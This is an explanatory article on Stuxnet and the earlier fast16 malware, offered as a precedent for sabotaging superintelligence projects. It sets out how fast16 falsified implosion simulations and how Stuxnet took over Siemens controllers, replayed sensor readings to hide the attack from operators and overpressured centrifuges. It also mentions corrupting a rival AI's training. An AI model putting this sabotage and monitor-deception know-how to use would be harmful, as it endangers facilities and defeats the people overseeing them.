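# Stuxnet and the cyber sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as a precedent for stopping dangerous technology

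## Uranium enrichment, industrial controllers and Iran's program up to 2005

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the uranium centrifuges at Natanz, a nuclear site in central Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists and analysts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally claimed it. It was part of a longer effort to slow Iran's nuclear program. That effort probably began around 2005 and had given way to open war by 2026.

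Stuxnet is the main historical example of states using computer sabotage to hold back a technology they thought too dangerous for a rival to have. Since 2025 some strategists have proposed doing the same to projects that aim at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. How far the Iranian case supports their proposal depends on how quickly Iran's centrifuges could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb, how often they broke down without sabotage, and what else the American and Israeli governments could have done.

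### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction on its own. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Reactor fuel contains up to about 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium usually contains 90%, according to *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), a background paper from Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight, which comes from three neutrons.

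The machine that does the sorting, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe it, is a hollow tube that spins at very high speed and contains uranium hexafluoride gas. The spin presses the heavier molecules harder against the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Without any flow inside the tube, the separation between axis and wall is

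$$\alpha_0 = \exp\left(\frac{(M_2 - M_1)\,v^2}{2RT}\right)$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the molecular weights of the lighter and heavier gas, $v$ is the speed of the tube's wall, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the temperature. The IR-1, the early model that Iran ran at Natanz, has a nominal wall speed of 334 meters per second, a figure in Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*. At room temperature the formula then gives about 1.07, so the gas at the axis is roughly 7% richer in uranium-235 than the gas at the wall. Designers multiply the effect by making the gas circulate along the tube, which carries the lighter isotope to the top and the heavier one to the bottom. With that circulation, typical centrifuges reach a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5. One pipe draws off the enriched product and another the depleted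 gas, known as tails.

That is still far too little for reactor fuel, and a single machine holds only a few grams of gas. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together in a cascade. Machines connected side by side form a stage, which increases the flow. The stages are then connected in a row to increase the enrichment, with each stage passing its product forward and its tails back. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study of the plant and the code that attacked it, Iran used cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages until 2012.

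Wood and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 stages are enough to produce weapons-grade uranium, even with first-generation machines. The operators of a plant that makes reactor fuel can feed its product back into the same cascades and begin turning it into weapons material within days, so the machines themselves don't show that a plant is civilian.

### How long one bomb's worth takes

The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting a machine or plant performs. Its definition rests on a value function, $V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, where $x$ is the share of uranium-235. Making $P$ kilograms of product from $F$ kilograms of feed, with $W$ kilograms of tails left over, takes

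$$\Delta U = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F).$$

Producing one kilogram of 93% enriched uranium from natural uranium at 0.7%, with 0.3% left in the tails, requires 232 kilograms of feed and 202 separative work units (SWU). *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist Holdren, gives both figures in its worked examples and estimates that an implosion bomb requires about 25 kilograms, or 5,050 SWU. Iran Watch estimates 19,464 SWU for five weapons, or about 3,890 each. The estimates differ because they assume different amounts of uranium per bomb, and the same formula gives the lower figure for 20 kilograms of 90% uranium.

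The amount of work an IR-1 does is less certain. Iran Watch calculates about 0.8 SWU a year from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) found averages near 0.5 for much of 2009, above 0.9 at times in 2010 and 0.74 by August 2011. At 0.8 SWU each, five thousand machines perform 4,000 SWU a year, so the 5,050 SWU needed for the larger bomb would take about 15 months.

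| Task for 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges | Work needed (SWU) | Months at 0.5 SWU a year each | Months at 0.8 | Months at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg of 93% uranium from natural uranium (Holdren) | 5,050 | 24 | 15 | 13 |
| One weapon's share of the lower estimate (Iran Watch) | 3,890 | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| 25 kg of 93% uranium from 5% uranium (Holdren) | 1,450 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The last row worried governments. By Holdren's arithmetic, enriching uranium to 5% takes 71% of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, so a country with a stock of low-enriched reactor fuel can do the rest in months.

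Outsiders doubted that a plant of this size was for electricity because a large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, and 5,000 IR-1s would supply less than 3% of that. The same machines could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in little over a year. But Iran had far fewer than 5,000 working centrifuges in 2005, and did not have that many enriching uranium until the spring of 2009.

### Why the IR-1 broke

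The IR-1 is based on a European design from the late 1960s or early 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for the enrichment consortium Urenco, copied the blueprints, built Pakistan's enrichment plant and later sold parts and drawings abroad. Albright and Walrond note that the Dutch original already suffered from excessive breakage, and Iran never seems to have overcome its faults.

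Some of the centrifuge's problems are mechanical. Its rotor consists of four aluminum tubes joined by three flexible steel bellows. A long rotor bends at certain natural frequencies, which it must pass through whenever it speeds up or slows down, so failures cluster at those moments. The bellows damp the shaking, but manufacturers have to machine every part very precisely, which Iran may not have mastered. Rising gas pressure is another danger because it forces more uranium hexafluoride into the rotor and strains it. If the pressure rises far enough, the gas turns solid, and the rotor loses its balance and crashes.

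Iran responded by running the machines gently. An official close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that Iran often spun them at 1,007 revolutions per second, which gave a wall speed of 316 meters per second instead of the nominal 334. Output in practice grows roughly with the square of the speed, so this lowered each machine's capacity by about a tenth. Langner suspects that Iran also lowered the gas pressure, which would help explain why the IR-1 delivered at best half of its theoretical output. Even so, officials close to the IAEA put normal failures at up to 10% a year. In a plant of 5,000 machines, that is up to 500 a year, or nearly ten a week. Iran could tolerate this because, as Langner argues, it built centrifuges faster than they crashed.

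A saboteur could exploit such a plant because the rotors were easy to break and operators who saw broken machines every week had little reason to suspect an attack. But the operators also had spares and a routine for replacing broken machines. Anyone who later wanted to count the damage from sabotage had to subtract the normal failure rate, which outsiders knew only roughly.

### Controllers, air gaps and zero-days

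A process that must keep running while machines constantly break needs automation. At Natanz, when a centrifuge began to vibrate, fast valves cut it off from its cascade while the rest kept running. Equipment of this sort is driven by programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a program and set valves or motors. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a PLC in its glossary entry *programmable logic controller* as a solid-state control system whose memory users can program for tasks such as timing, counting and control.

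According to Langner, a single Siemens controller at Natanz could handle the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Other controllers ran the frequency converters, which set the speed of the centrifuge motors. Iran obtained Siemens processors of this second general type in 2002 or 2003, according to Albright and colleagues, and the IAEA established that Iran had probably diverted them to its nuclear program. Siemens then stopped selling them to Iran. These controllers run whatever program is in their memory, so anyone who changes the program controls the machinery and can also falsify the readings operators see.

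The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, a separation known as an air gap. The US Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) defines an air gap as one in which the systems have no physical connection and any data passes between them manually, under human control. Manual transfers can still let malware in, because engineers have to load programs and updates from laptops or removable drives that may be infected.

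To reach that laptop, malware first has to get onto ordinary computers. It can do this with the help of a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not know about when attackers use it, so no fix exists yet. NIST's *zero day attack* also covers flaws in hardware and firmware. A zero-day loses much of its value once somebody notices it, so attackers have a reason to use few of them.

Langner sorts these elements into three layers: the ordinary computers through which malware spreads, the industrial controllers it manipulates, and the physical equipment it damages. To break a centrifuge, an attacker must exploit a weakness in each layer, which requires detailed knowledge of the plant as well as software skill.

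### Iran's program to August 2005

The United States helped Iran start its nuclear program in the 1950s. After the 1979 revolution, most foreign partners withdrew, and the United States and Eurodif, a French-based consortium in which Iran held a share, stopped supplying it with enriched uranium. Iran has argued ever since that it cannot depend on foreign fuel. In 1987 it received its first centrifuge drawings and components from Khan's network, and it kept the resulting work secret for more than 15 years.

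In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site at Natanz. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited that month and reported 160 finished centrifuges, with 1,000 more under construction. Inspectors later found enrichment experiments that Iran should have declared, documents related to making nuclear weapons, and traces of highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed the traces on contaminated imports, and ElBaradei reported in September 2005 that most of them did come from imported components.

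In late 2003, after negotiations with Britain, France and Germany, Iran suspended enrichment and signed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but which Iran never ratified. By June 2004 it was making centrifuges again. A further agreement, reached in Paris in November 2004, renewed the suspension while talks continued. The talks stalled because Iran would not discuss a permanent end to enrichment and the Europeans, under American pressure, would not accept enrichment on Iranian soil. In August 2005, just after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president, Iran broke the seals at Isfahan, where it converts uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. It resumed enrichment in January 2006.

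It is debatable how much time the suspension gained. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later said that Iran had accepted it only in areas where it had no technical problems. Langner infers that engineers used the pause to solve the problems they did have, perhaps including the pressure control of the cascades, and that Iran restarted once they had succeeded. Wood and colleagues attribute the restart more to the collapse of the talks and the program's popularity at home. Both explanations may be right, and under either one, people could still learn how to run the machines while they were sealed.

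### Whether weapons work stopped in 2003

A nuclear weapon requires more than enriched uranium. Other governments gave the IAEA documents that described tests of detonators and firing equipment, and the design of a missile reentry vehicle that could hold a nuclear warhead. Iran called the documents fabrications. In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. Iran denies ever having had such a program.

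Wood and colleagues found the 2007 American judgment consistent with the documents, which all dated from before 2004. But documents that other states choose to hand over are weak evidence of what happened afterwards. As of May 2008, the IAEA could not certify that the program was entirely peaceful. In 2012 US officials said they still held their 2007 view but had also found evidence of some continued weapons-related activity.

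The halt, if it was complete, covered weapon design but not enrichment. Wood and colleagues regard the centrifuge plant as the most significant step towards a bomb and think Iran could have worked out the remaining details quickly. That makes the dispute over the halt less important, but it still affects what there was to sabotage in 2005. The targets were mainly centrifuges if the design work had ended, and included that work if it had not.

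### The choice in Washington and Jerusalem

Counterproliferation means active measures, such as sabotage or bombing, to stop a state from acquiring a weapon. The term excludes treaties and export controls. By August 2005 the American and Israeli governments could accept Iran's program, bargain over it, bomb it or sabotage it.

Accepting enrichment in Iran would have meant relying on inspectors, who are supposed to detect an attempt to build a bomb early enough for other governments to react but do not prevent it themselves. A large enough centrifuge plant could produce weapons material before those governments agreed on a response. Negotiations over enrichment in Iran had just failed, and in March 2006 the Bush administration ruled it out entirely. The next negotiated limits on enrichment came in an interim deal in November 2013, followed by the nuclear agreement of 2015.

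Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Natanz was a harder target because its main halls lay underground, and in 2004 Iran reinforced the roof with concrete and covered it with 22 meters of earth. Outsiders also could not be sure that Natanz was Iran's only enrichment plant. Centrifuges use little electricity and leak almost no gas, and Wood and colleagues calculate that a covert plant able to turn reactor fuel into weapons material could fit in a 500-square-meter building, which satellite images alone would not reveal.

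The two governments reportedly chose sabotage, under the code name Olympic Games, as a way to delay the program without an open attack. Albright and colleagues judged in 2010 that efforts to disrupt Iran's illicit purchasing had significantly slowed its centrifuge program with little collateral damage. They saw the appeal of a cyber attack over a military strike, but warned that malware could spread beyond its target and that hostile states might copy it.

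Stuxnet may also have had a cruder precedent. Albright and colleagues repeat a report that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with Turkish frequency converters in use at the Natanz pilot plant, with limited damage. The account is secondhand and therefore weak evidence, but the method is plausible. Iran bought much of its equipment through smugglers because export controls closed the normal market, and buyers who rely on smugglers have few ways to check who handled the goods before they arrived.

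## 2005: malware that falsified nuclear weapon simulations

The earliest known sabotage tool that analysts connect with the campaign against Iran is malware called fast16. Once inside a network, it falsified computer simulations of the kind that engineers use to design an implosion bomb. It did not target centrifuges. Its developers compiled it in the summer of 2005, around the time Iran broke the seals at Isfahan, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2026.

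In an implosion bomb, high explosives around a uranium core drive a metal plate into it, compressing the uranium until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. A country that hides its weapons program cannot easily work out the necessary force by experiment, so its engineers calculate it. According to the journalist Kim Zetter's article in Zero Day, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright believes that Iran's weapons research continued after 2003 on a much smaller scale and only on computers. If he is right, computer simulations were the main weapon-design work left to sabotage.

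### How it reached the simulations

*Fast16*, published by the security firm Symantec in May 2026, gives the fullest account of how the malware worked. Its two main parts were a carrier program that copied itself from machine to machine and a driver (a low-level component of the operating system) that did the tampering.

Before installing itself, the carrier checked for 18 security products and stopped if it found any, unless its operators had forced the installation. It then searched for other Windows computers, checked that each had a local network address, copied itself to them through shared folders and repeated the process. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), which first described the malware, reports that the copying relied on default or weak administrator passwords.

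The address check confined fast16 to the target's own network, so somebody had to bring it into each organization separately. It was also unlikely to reach the computers of outsiders who might report it, whereas Stuxnet later did spread to such computers. The carrier could hold several spreading methods but used only one in the known sample, so other versions may have behaved differently.

The malware spread within the network so that an engineer who distrusted a result and repeated the calculation on a nearby infected computer would get the same error. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne called this "the right wrong answer" in an interview for *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026). A computer outside the network would still have given the true result, as would one inside it that ran any of the 18 security products, unless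 the operators had forced an installation there.

The driver loaded when the computer started. It examined program files as the computer read them from disk, picked out those built with Intel's compiler, and compared their instructions with 101 stored patterns. It changed any instructions that matched in memory, while the engineer opened what looked like an ordinary copy of the software.

Symantec identified two programs that match the patterns, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. LS-DYNA began at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, in the 1970s and became a commercial product in the 1980s. Engineers use it mostly to simulate things like car crashes, but it can also model explosions and metals under extreme pressure. AUTODYN has similar uses. The patterns may also fit a third program, which Symantec could not identify.

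### What it did to the numbers

Most users of LS-DYNA could have worked on an infected machine for years without getting a wrong answer, because several conditions had to hold before fast16 changed anything. The user had to have chosen one of three equations of state for high explosives, which are formulas for how a material's pressure changes with its volume or density. Next, some quantity in the simulation had to reach five times its starting value, which restricted the tampering to runs in which a detonation was well under way. Finally, the density of the simulated material had to reach 30 grams per cubic centimeter, which, according to Symantec, uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion.

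An independent analysis of the code supports this account. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, a blog post from April 2026, had already found the factor of five and the values 19.0, 48.0 and 60.0, but did not establish what the values measured. They make sense as densities, since ordinary solid uranium has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimeter and Symantec's account gives 48 and 60 as end points of the tampering.

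Above the threshold, fast16 reduced the stress values that the program calculated for the material. These values represent the pressure inside the compressed uranium. In LS-DYNA the reduction followed a straight line, from 100% of the true value at a density of 30 to 1% at 60. For a density $\rho$ between those limits, the share of the true value that remained was

$$s(\rho) = 1 - 0.99\,\frac{\rho - 30}{60 - 30}.$$

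At 33 grams per cubic centimeter this gives $1 - 0.099 = 0.901$, so the program used about 90% of the true value. The 60 only set the slope, so a simulation didn't have to get near it.

The slopes for AUTODYN varied by software version. The same straight-line calculation, applied to the end points Symantec lists, gives the following values.

| Program and slope | Share of true value at 31 g/cm³ | At 33 | At 36 | Density at which the cut reaches 5% |
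|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA, falling to 1% at 60 | 97% | 90% | 80% | 31.5 |
| AUTODYN, falling to 42% at 60 | 98% | 94% | 88% | 32.6 |
| AUTODYN, falling to 8% at 48 | 95% | 85% | 69% | 31.0 |
| AUTODYN, falling to 10% at 47 | 95% | 84% | 68% | 30.9 |
| AUTODYN, falling to 10% at 40 | 91% | 73% | 46% | 30.6 |

Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual if the malware lowered the correct values by 1 to 5%. The cuts stay that small only in a narrow band above the threshold, which ends at 31.5 in LS-DYNA and before 31 in the steepest AUTODYN version. A third mechanism in the code scaled its output down to 10% and kept it there, which does not seem subtle. Whether the engineers would have noticed depends largely on how dense their simulated cores became, which no outsider has published.

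These figures contradict some early descriptions. *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a reply to SentinelOne by the Chinese security firm Antiy, placed the changes in the fifth or sixth significant digit and warned that bridges and dams might fail years later. Antiy wrote it in April, before Symantec had worked out the trigger. Cuts of several percent are thousands of times larger, and they begin only at a density that no bridge simulation reaches.

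### What the engineers would have concluded

Zero Day, drawing on interviews with Albright and two Symantec researchers, interprets the lower pressure as a sign of a failing bomb design. On this account, the graphs made it look as if the core had not reached supercriticality, the state in which a chain reaction grows into an explosion, when the real numbers showed that it had. Engineers might then have added explosives or changed their equations to solve a problem that did not exist. Albright expects that this would have wasted time and money and hurt morale, but he highly doubts that the false figures would have ended up in real hardware and caused an unexpected explosion.

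However, when Symantec's researchers modeled compression to 33 grams per cubic centimeter with the tampering active, the simulated material compressed more than it should have. This is probably because such programs calculate in small time steps, and the stress at one step determines how the material moves in the next. If the malware lowers the stress, the simulated metal resists less and collapses further. Engineers could therefore have mistaken a weak design for a good one if they looked at the density, or thought a good design was failing if they looked at the pressure.

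In April, before anyone had confirmed what the simulations were about, Reversemode guessed that the false results would make engineers think a material was stronger than it was, so that the real object would fail early. In a later analysis, Reversemode (2026) agreed with Symantec that the target was the design of the mechanism that compresses the uranium core. The compression test still somewhat supports the worry about overconfidence.

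Symantec also says the results may simply have stopped making sense. Fast16 altered some output values but not others that depend on them, so an expert might have noticed that pressure and density were inconsistent. This explanation requires the fewest assumptions about which graph the engineers watched or how much they trusted it. Nonsensical results would still have slowed the engineers down, though probably less than false results they believed, because people who can see that a program is malfunctioning will look for another way to do the calculation.

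### Ten versions of the software

There is some evidence that the engineers did look for another way. The 101 patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. If the attackers added the groups in the order they appear, they added support for at least one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw strange results, blamed the software and went back to an earlier release, which the attackers then had to cover as well.

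Vikram Thakur, one of the Symantec researchers, inferred from the order of the list that the developers may have been receiving continuing intelligence about which version the engineers were using. That would mean a source inside the organization or lasting access to its computers. The inference is reasonable but based on a single sample. The developers could also have added an old version because they had just obtained a copy of it, or because a second group of engineers was using it.

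The driver dates from July 2005 and already covered all ten versions, so unless the developers collected them all at once, they had been at work for some time. The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads, calls it a multi-year operation in an analysis carried in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*. The developers therefore did at least part of their work while Iran was negotiating with the Europeans and had suspended enrichment.

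### How researchers found it

In April 2017 a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One set, named Territorial Dispute, helped NSA operators recognize other hackers' software on computers they had broken into. It included a list of driver names, with notes on whether to treat each as friendly or to pull back. The note beside "fast16" read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

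The leak contained the name but not the malware. On the podcast What's Up with Tech?, Guerrero-Saade recalls that the line was "like catnip" for security researchers. He and a colleague, Silas Cutler, began searching for the malware, partly by looking for programs with a built-in interpreter for Lua, a small programming language used in several state hacking tools. In October 2017, somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs, and Guerrero-Saade found it there in 2019. A file path that the developers had left inside the carrier contained the word "fast16", which tied the sample to the leaked list.

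Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, tried for years to work out what the file's code did and eventually turned to AI. They presented the result at a conference in Singapore in April 2026. By then they knew that the driver corrupted high-precision calculations, and they had searched a large collection of software from the period for programs that matched its patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA; PKPM, a Chinese structural engineering program; and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modeling water. Symantec settled on LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN a few weeks later.

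SentinelOne has since rebuilt the investigation as a test for AI models. *AI vs AI* (SentinelOne, 2026) reports that two of six model families completed all eight stages, and that both made real errors. These results are a reason to give weight to the checks by Symantec and Reversemode, who worked from the code themselves.

### Whether it came before Stuxnet

SentinelOne claims that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, which is true only if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery in 2010. The Hacker News (2026) dates it from the earliest known version, which makes the gap two years. Antiy calls the five-year figure wrong because attackers had placed Stuxnet at Natanz well before anyone noticed it and had begun preparations as early as 2005. Zero Day treats the two as parts of one campaign from the same period, because in November 2005 somebody registered internet domains for controlling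 Stuxnet.

All of them accept the 2005 date for fast16. Three of its components carry compilation dates between June 6 and August 30 of that year. Developers can fake such dates, but the code fits the period because it spread among Windows 2000 and XP machines, and its driver will not run on Windows 7 or later. Fast16 was therefore finished before any known version of Stuxnet, though the planning of the two overlapped. If the same governments built both, they were working against the bomb design and the enrichment plant at the same time, rather than turning to centrifuges because an attack on simulations had failed.

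### Who built it, and against whom

Nobody has claimed responsibility for fast16. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment when Fountain asked, and the Israeli military did not respond. The best evidence for American involvement is the leaked list. An instruction to NSA operators to ignore a driver makes most sense if the driver belonged to the NSA or a friendly service. The instruction doesn't show which of them wrote the code, and Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely author.

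Other clues are weaker. The files contain markers from a style of version control that was common on Unix systems in the 1970s and 1980s. SentinelOne takes this as a sign of long-serving engineers from a government or military setting, but the markers narrow down only the kind of programmer, not the country. Antiy treats fast16 as an American military operation and says that SentinelOne timed its publication as psychological warfare in the Middle East. Both firms have an interest in the accounts they give. SentinelOne, for example, holds many US federal contracts. Other researchers have been able to examine the code, so what it does can be checked without relying on either firm.

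Several facts suggest that Iran was the target. According to Albright, academic publications show that Iranians were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at about the right time. The Iranian archive that Israel obtained in 2018 included a video of a simulated implosion, the type of calculation that fast16 corrupted. A review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found many recent Iranian studies that probably violate the 2015 nuclear agreement's ban on computer models of nuclear explosive devices. These studies are too recent to show what anyone was running in 2005, but they suggest a lasting interest in such modeling.

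Zero Day writes that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran. Albright himself is more cautious, saying that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran. He does not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria, and his institute's headline calls Iran only "a credible target". His caution seems right, because the code does not identify a specific location and both simulation programs were on sale in many countries.

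Even if Iran was the target, fast16 does little to settle whether Iranian weapons work stopped in 2003. It shows that somebody thought simulations were worth corrupting in 2005. Albright notes that between 2003 and 2005 intelligence agencies believed the weapons program was active. The Americans changed their assessment in 2007, while Israeli and German agencies have maintained that Iran resumed the work in 2005. If Thakur is right that the developers were following real engineers from one software version to the next, those engineers were running implosion simulations. But the sample doesn't show when each update was made, and some could have come before any halt in 2003.

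### What sabotaged calculations can cost

No one has documented that fast16 delayed or otherwise affected Iran's program or any other. It isn't known when the operators released it, or whether the victims ever found it. SentinelOne refers to an attack in 2005, and Reversemode thinks it probably succeeded. The leaked list makes it likely that fast16 was in use somewhere, since NSA operators would hardly need a note about a driver they could never encounter.

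A delay would be hard to measure even with access to the engineers. The Iranian documents show that the weapons program had design problems and gaps in scientific knowledge before 2003, and Albright thinks these probably persisted while fast16 was active. A team with those problems expects simulations to fail. A wasted month of calculation also leaves almost no evidence, unlike broken centrifuges, which leave scrap that someone can count.

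Sabotage of computation also depends more on how the victims respond. Operators must replace a crashed centrifuge whether or not they understand why it crashed. A false result destroys no equipment, and it wastes engineers' time only while they believe it or search for its cause. Once they suspect the computers, they can repeat the work on a clean machine with a fresh copy of the software, although they may have to recheck years of earlier results and may never fully trust the new ones. Corrupting the training of a rival's AI model would also depend on the victim not checking.

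Secrecy therefore mattered more for fast16 than for a weapon that breaks machines, and fast16 stayed secret for a very long time. Even after a sample was uploaded to VirusTotal, almost none of the site's antivirus engines flagged it. Thakur points out that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers, so engineers with a bad result would have blamed their physics, their explosives or the software vendor before suspecting an attacker.

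## 2006 to 2009: the first version of Stuxnet and how it entered Natanz

The first known version of Stuxnet attacked the valves that protected Iran's centrifuges. It trapped gas in the cascades at Natanz until the pressure strained the rotors, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal in November 2007, but according to Langner, nobody identified it as malware for about six years, and then only with the help of what analysts had learned from later versions. That copy is good evidence of how the attack worked, but the evidence about who ordered it comes almost entirely from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

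### How the operation began

In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that President George W. Bush's administration had started the operation, code-named Olympic Games, in 2006. On Sanger's account, General James Cartwright, then head of US Strategic Command, and a group of intelligence officials proposed to Bush a plan to get malicious code into the controllers at Natanz. The Americans brought in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. The Israelis knew a great deal about the plant, and the Americans hoped that involving Israel would dissuade it from bombing the plant. Bush advised Barack Obama to keep the program going, and Obama expanded it.

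Neither government has acknowledged any of this. Langner guesses that Sanger had five to ten high-ranking sources and thinks they were eager to take credit, so the more flattering details deserve some doubt. The operation's existence is less doubtful. The US Justice Department investigated Cartwright over the leak, and in 2015 officials told the Washington Post that the case had stalled because a trial might force the government to confirm a joint operation with Israel.

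Some dates come from the malware itself, so they don't depend on anyone's word. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that the malware reported to servers in the United States, Canada, France and Thailand that posed as the website of an advertising agency. The domains date from November 2005, so some preparation probably came before Bush's approval. The code stopped contacting those servers after January 11, 2009, and stopped spreading after July 4 of that year. The January date, nine days before Obama took office, may mark the end of Bush's authorization, though nothing in the code confirms that. Parts of the code come from the same software platform as Flame, a spying program that unnamed officials have also attributed to the United States and Israel.

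### The system that kept Natanz running

Iran could run thousands of fragile machines only because it had what Langner calls a Cascade Protection System. A spinning centrifuge stores a lot of energy. When one crashes, most of that energy becomes heat, and a pulse of hot gas rushes into the pipes, where it can wreck other machines. Fast valves isolate a vibrating centrifuge to contain that pulse. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), each machine has three valves, for feed, product and tails, and they close within milliseconds.

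Closing those valves can raise the pressure in a stage, because if several machines are cut off before technicians can replace them, the remaining machines have to take more gas. Iran therefore fitted every stage with an exhaust valve. When the pressure passed a set level, a small pressure controller opened the valve and released gas into the dump system, the piping that operators normally use only to empty a cascade in an emergency. Langner thinks Iran developed this arrangement itself, because Pakistan never seems to have had so many failures and the Siemens controllers involved went on sale only in 1999.

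Broken centrifuges were so common that Iran made no effort to hide them. The control room displays showed each running centrifuge as a green dot and each isolated one as a gray dot. A few gray dots are visible in official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. The same Siemens controllers operated the isolation valves and could adjust the pressure controllers. Anyone who took over the Siemens controllers could use the valves to trap gas in a cascade and the pressure controllers to stop it from escaping.

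### Taking over the controllers

The malware first infected Windows computers that ran Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program controllers. It replaced the component that Step 7 uses to communicate with a controller, which let it add its own code to whatever the engineers had loaded onto the controller.

Before doing so, the malware checked that it had reached Natanz by reading the labels that engineers give every valve and sensor in a control program. According to McDonald and colleagues, the labels had to refer to modules numbered A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades in a module and up to 164 centrifuges in a cascade. If the labels gave stage numbers, there could be at most 15 stages, each with no more centrifuges than Iran had installed in that stage. The malware then scored the cascades and chose the six that fitted best. On a controller in an ordinary factory, it would have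 found no match and done nothing.

Once installed on a controller, the malicious code sat between the plant's own program and the equipment. Most of the time it passed signals back and forth. During an attack, it gave the plant's program false sensor readings and ignored its commands, so the program kept running but had no effect on the valves.

To produce the false readings, the malware took 21 snapshots of the real sensor readings, one second apart, shortly before the attack and replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. Because the control room got its data from the controllers, its displays and automatic alarms received the same loop. Pressure in a working cascade varies slightly from moment to moment, so a single frozen value might have looked odd. To spot the replay, an operator would have had to notice that the same 21 seconds of readings kept repeating.

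### What happened inside a cascade

The malware waited for the plant to settle before it attacked, which could take about 30 days. The valves had to be stable and most of the pressures within the expected range. Every cascade had to be either shut down or at least three days into a run. In addition, either one cascade had to have been running for more than 35 days, or all of them together had to have accumulated more than 297 days. These conditions made an attack unlikely while a cascade was starting up, when engineers would have been watching closely.

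Then it closed the isolation valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each chosen cascade. It picked the machines partly at random, but the number in each stage was fixed. The counts below are from McDonald and colleagues, with neighboring stages added together.

| Stages | Centrifuges | Cut off during the attack | Still open to the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (product end) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3–9 | 76 | 57 | 19 |
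| 10 (where feed gas enters) | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 11–13 | 48 | 37 | 11 |
| 14–15 (tails end) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Whole cascade | 164 | 110 | 54 |

Gas kept entering at stage 10 but could no longer leave through either end, so the pressure rose in the 54 centrifuges that were still open. The exhaust valves should have relieved it. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware kept them shut by altering the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the pressure controllers treated any reading as normal.

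This phase ended when the pressure near the feed stage reached five times its expected value, or after about two hours at most. The malware then opened nearly all of 25 other valves, blocked any changes for about seven minutes and went back to waiting. A full cycle usually took at least a month.

Analysts disagree about what those other valves were. McDonald and colleagues treat them as valves that control the flow of gas into or out of a stage or the whole cascade. The Langner Group, Langner's firm, argues that the first fifteen were exhaust valves, because a screen filmed in the Natanz control room shows gas flowing through them only out of the centrifuges and into a separate collecting pipe, the dump line. The Institute for Science and International Security also places most of the valves on the dump line. The video makes this account the more convincing one. If it is right, the last step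 of the attack emptied the cascade and removed much of the evidence of high pressure before the real readings came back.

### Gradual wear or quick destruction

Langner thinks the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early, though not necessarily during the attack. They could have let the pressure keep rising until the gas turned solid, which he estimates would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller. Instead, the code monitored the machines closely and stopped before the pressure got that high.

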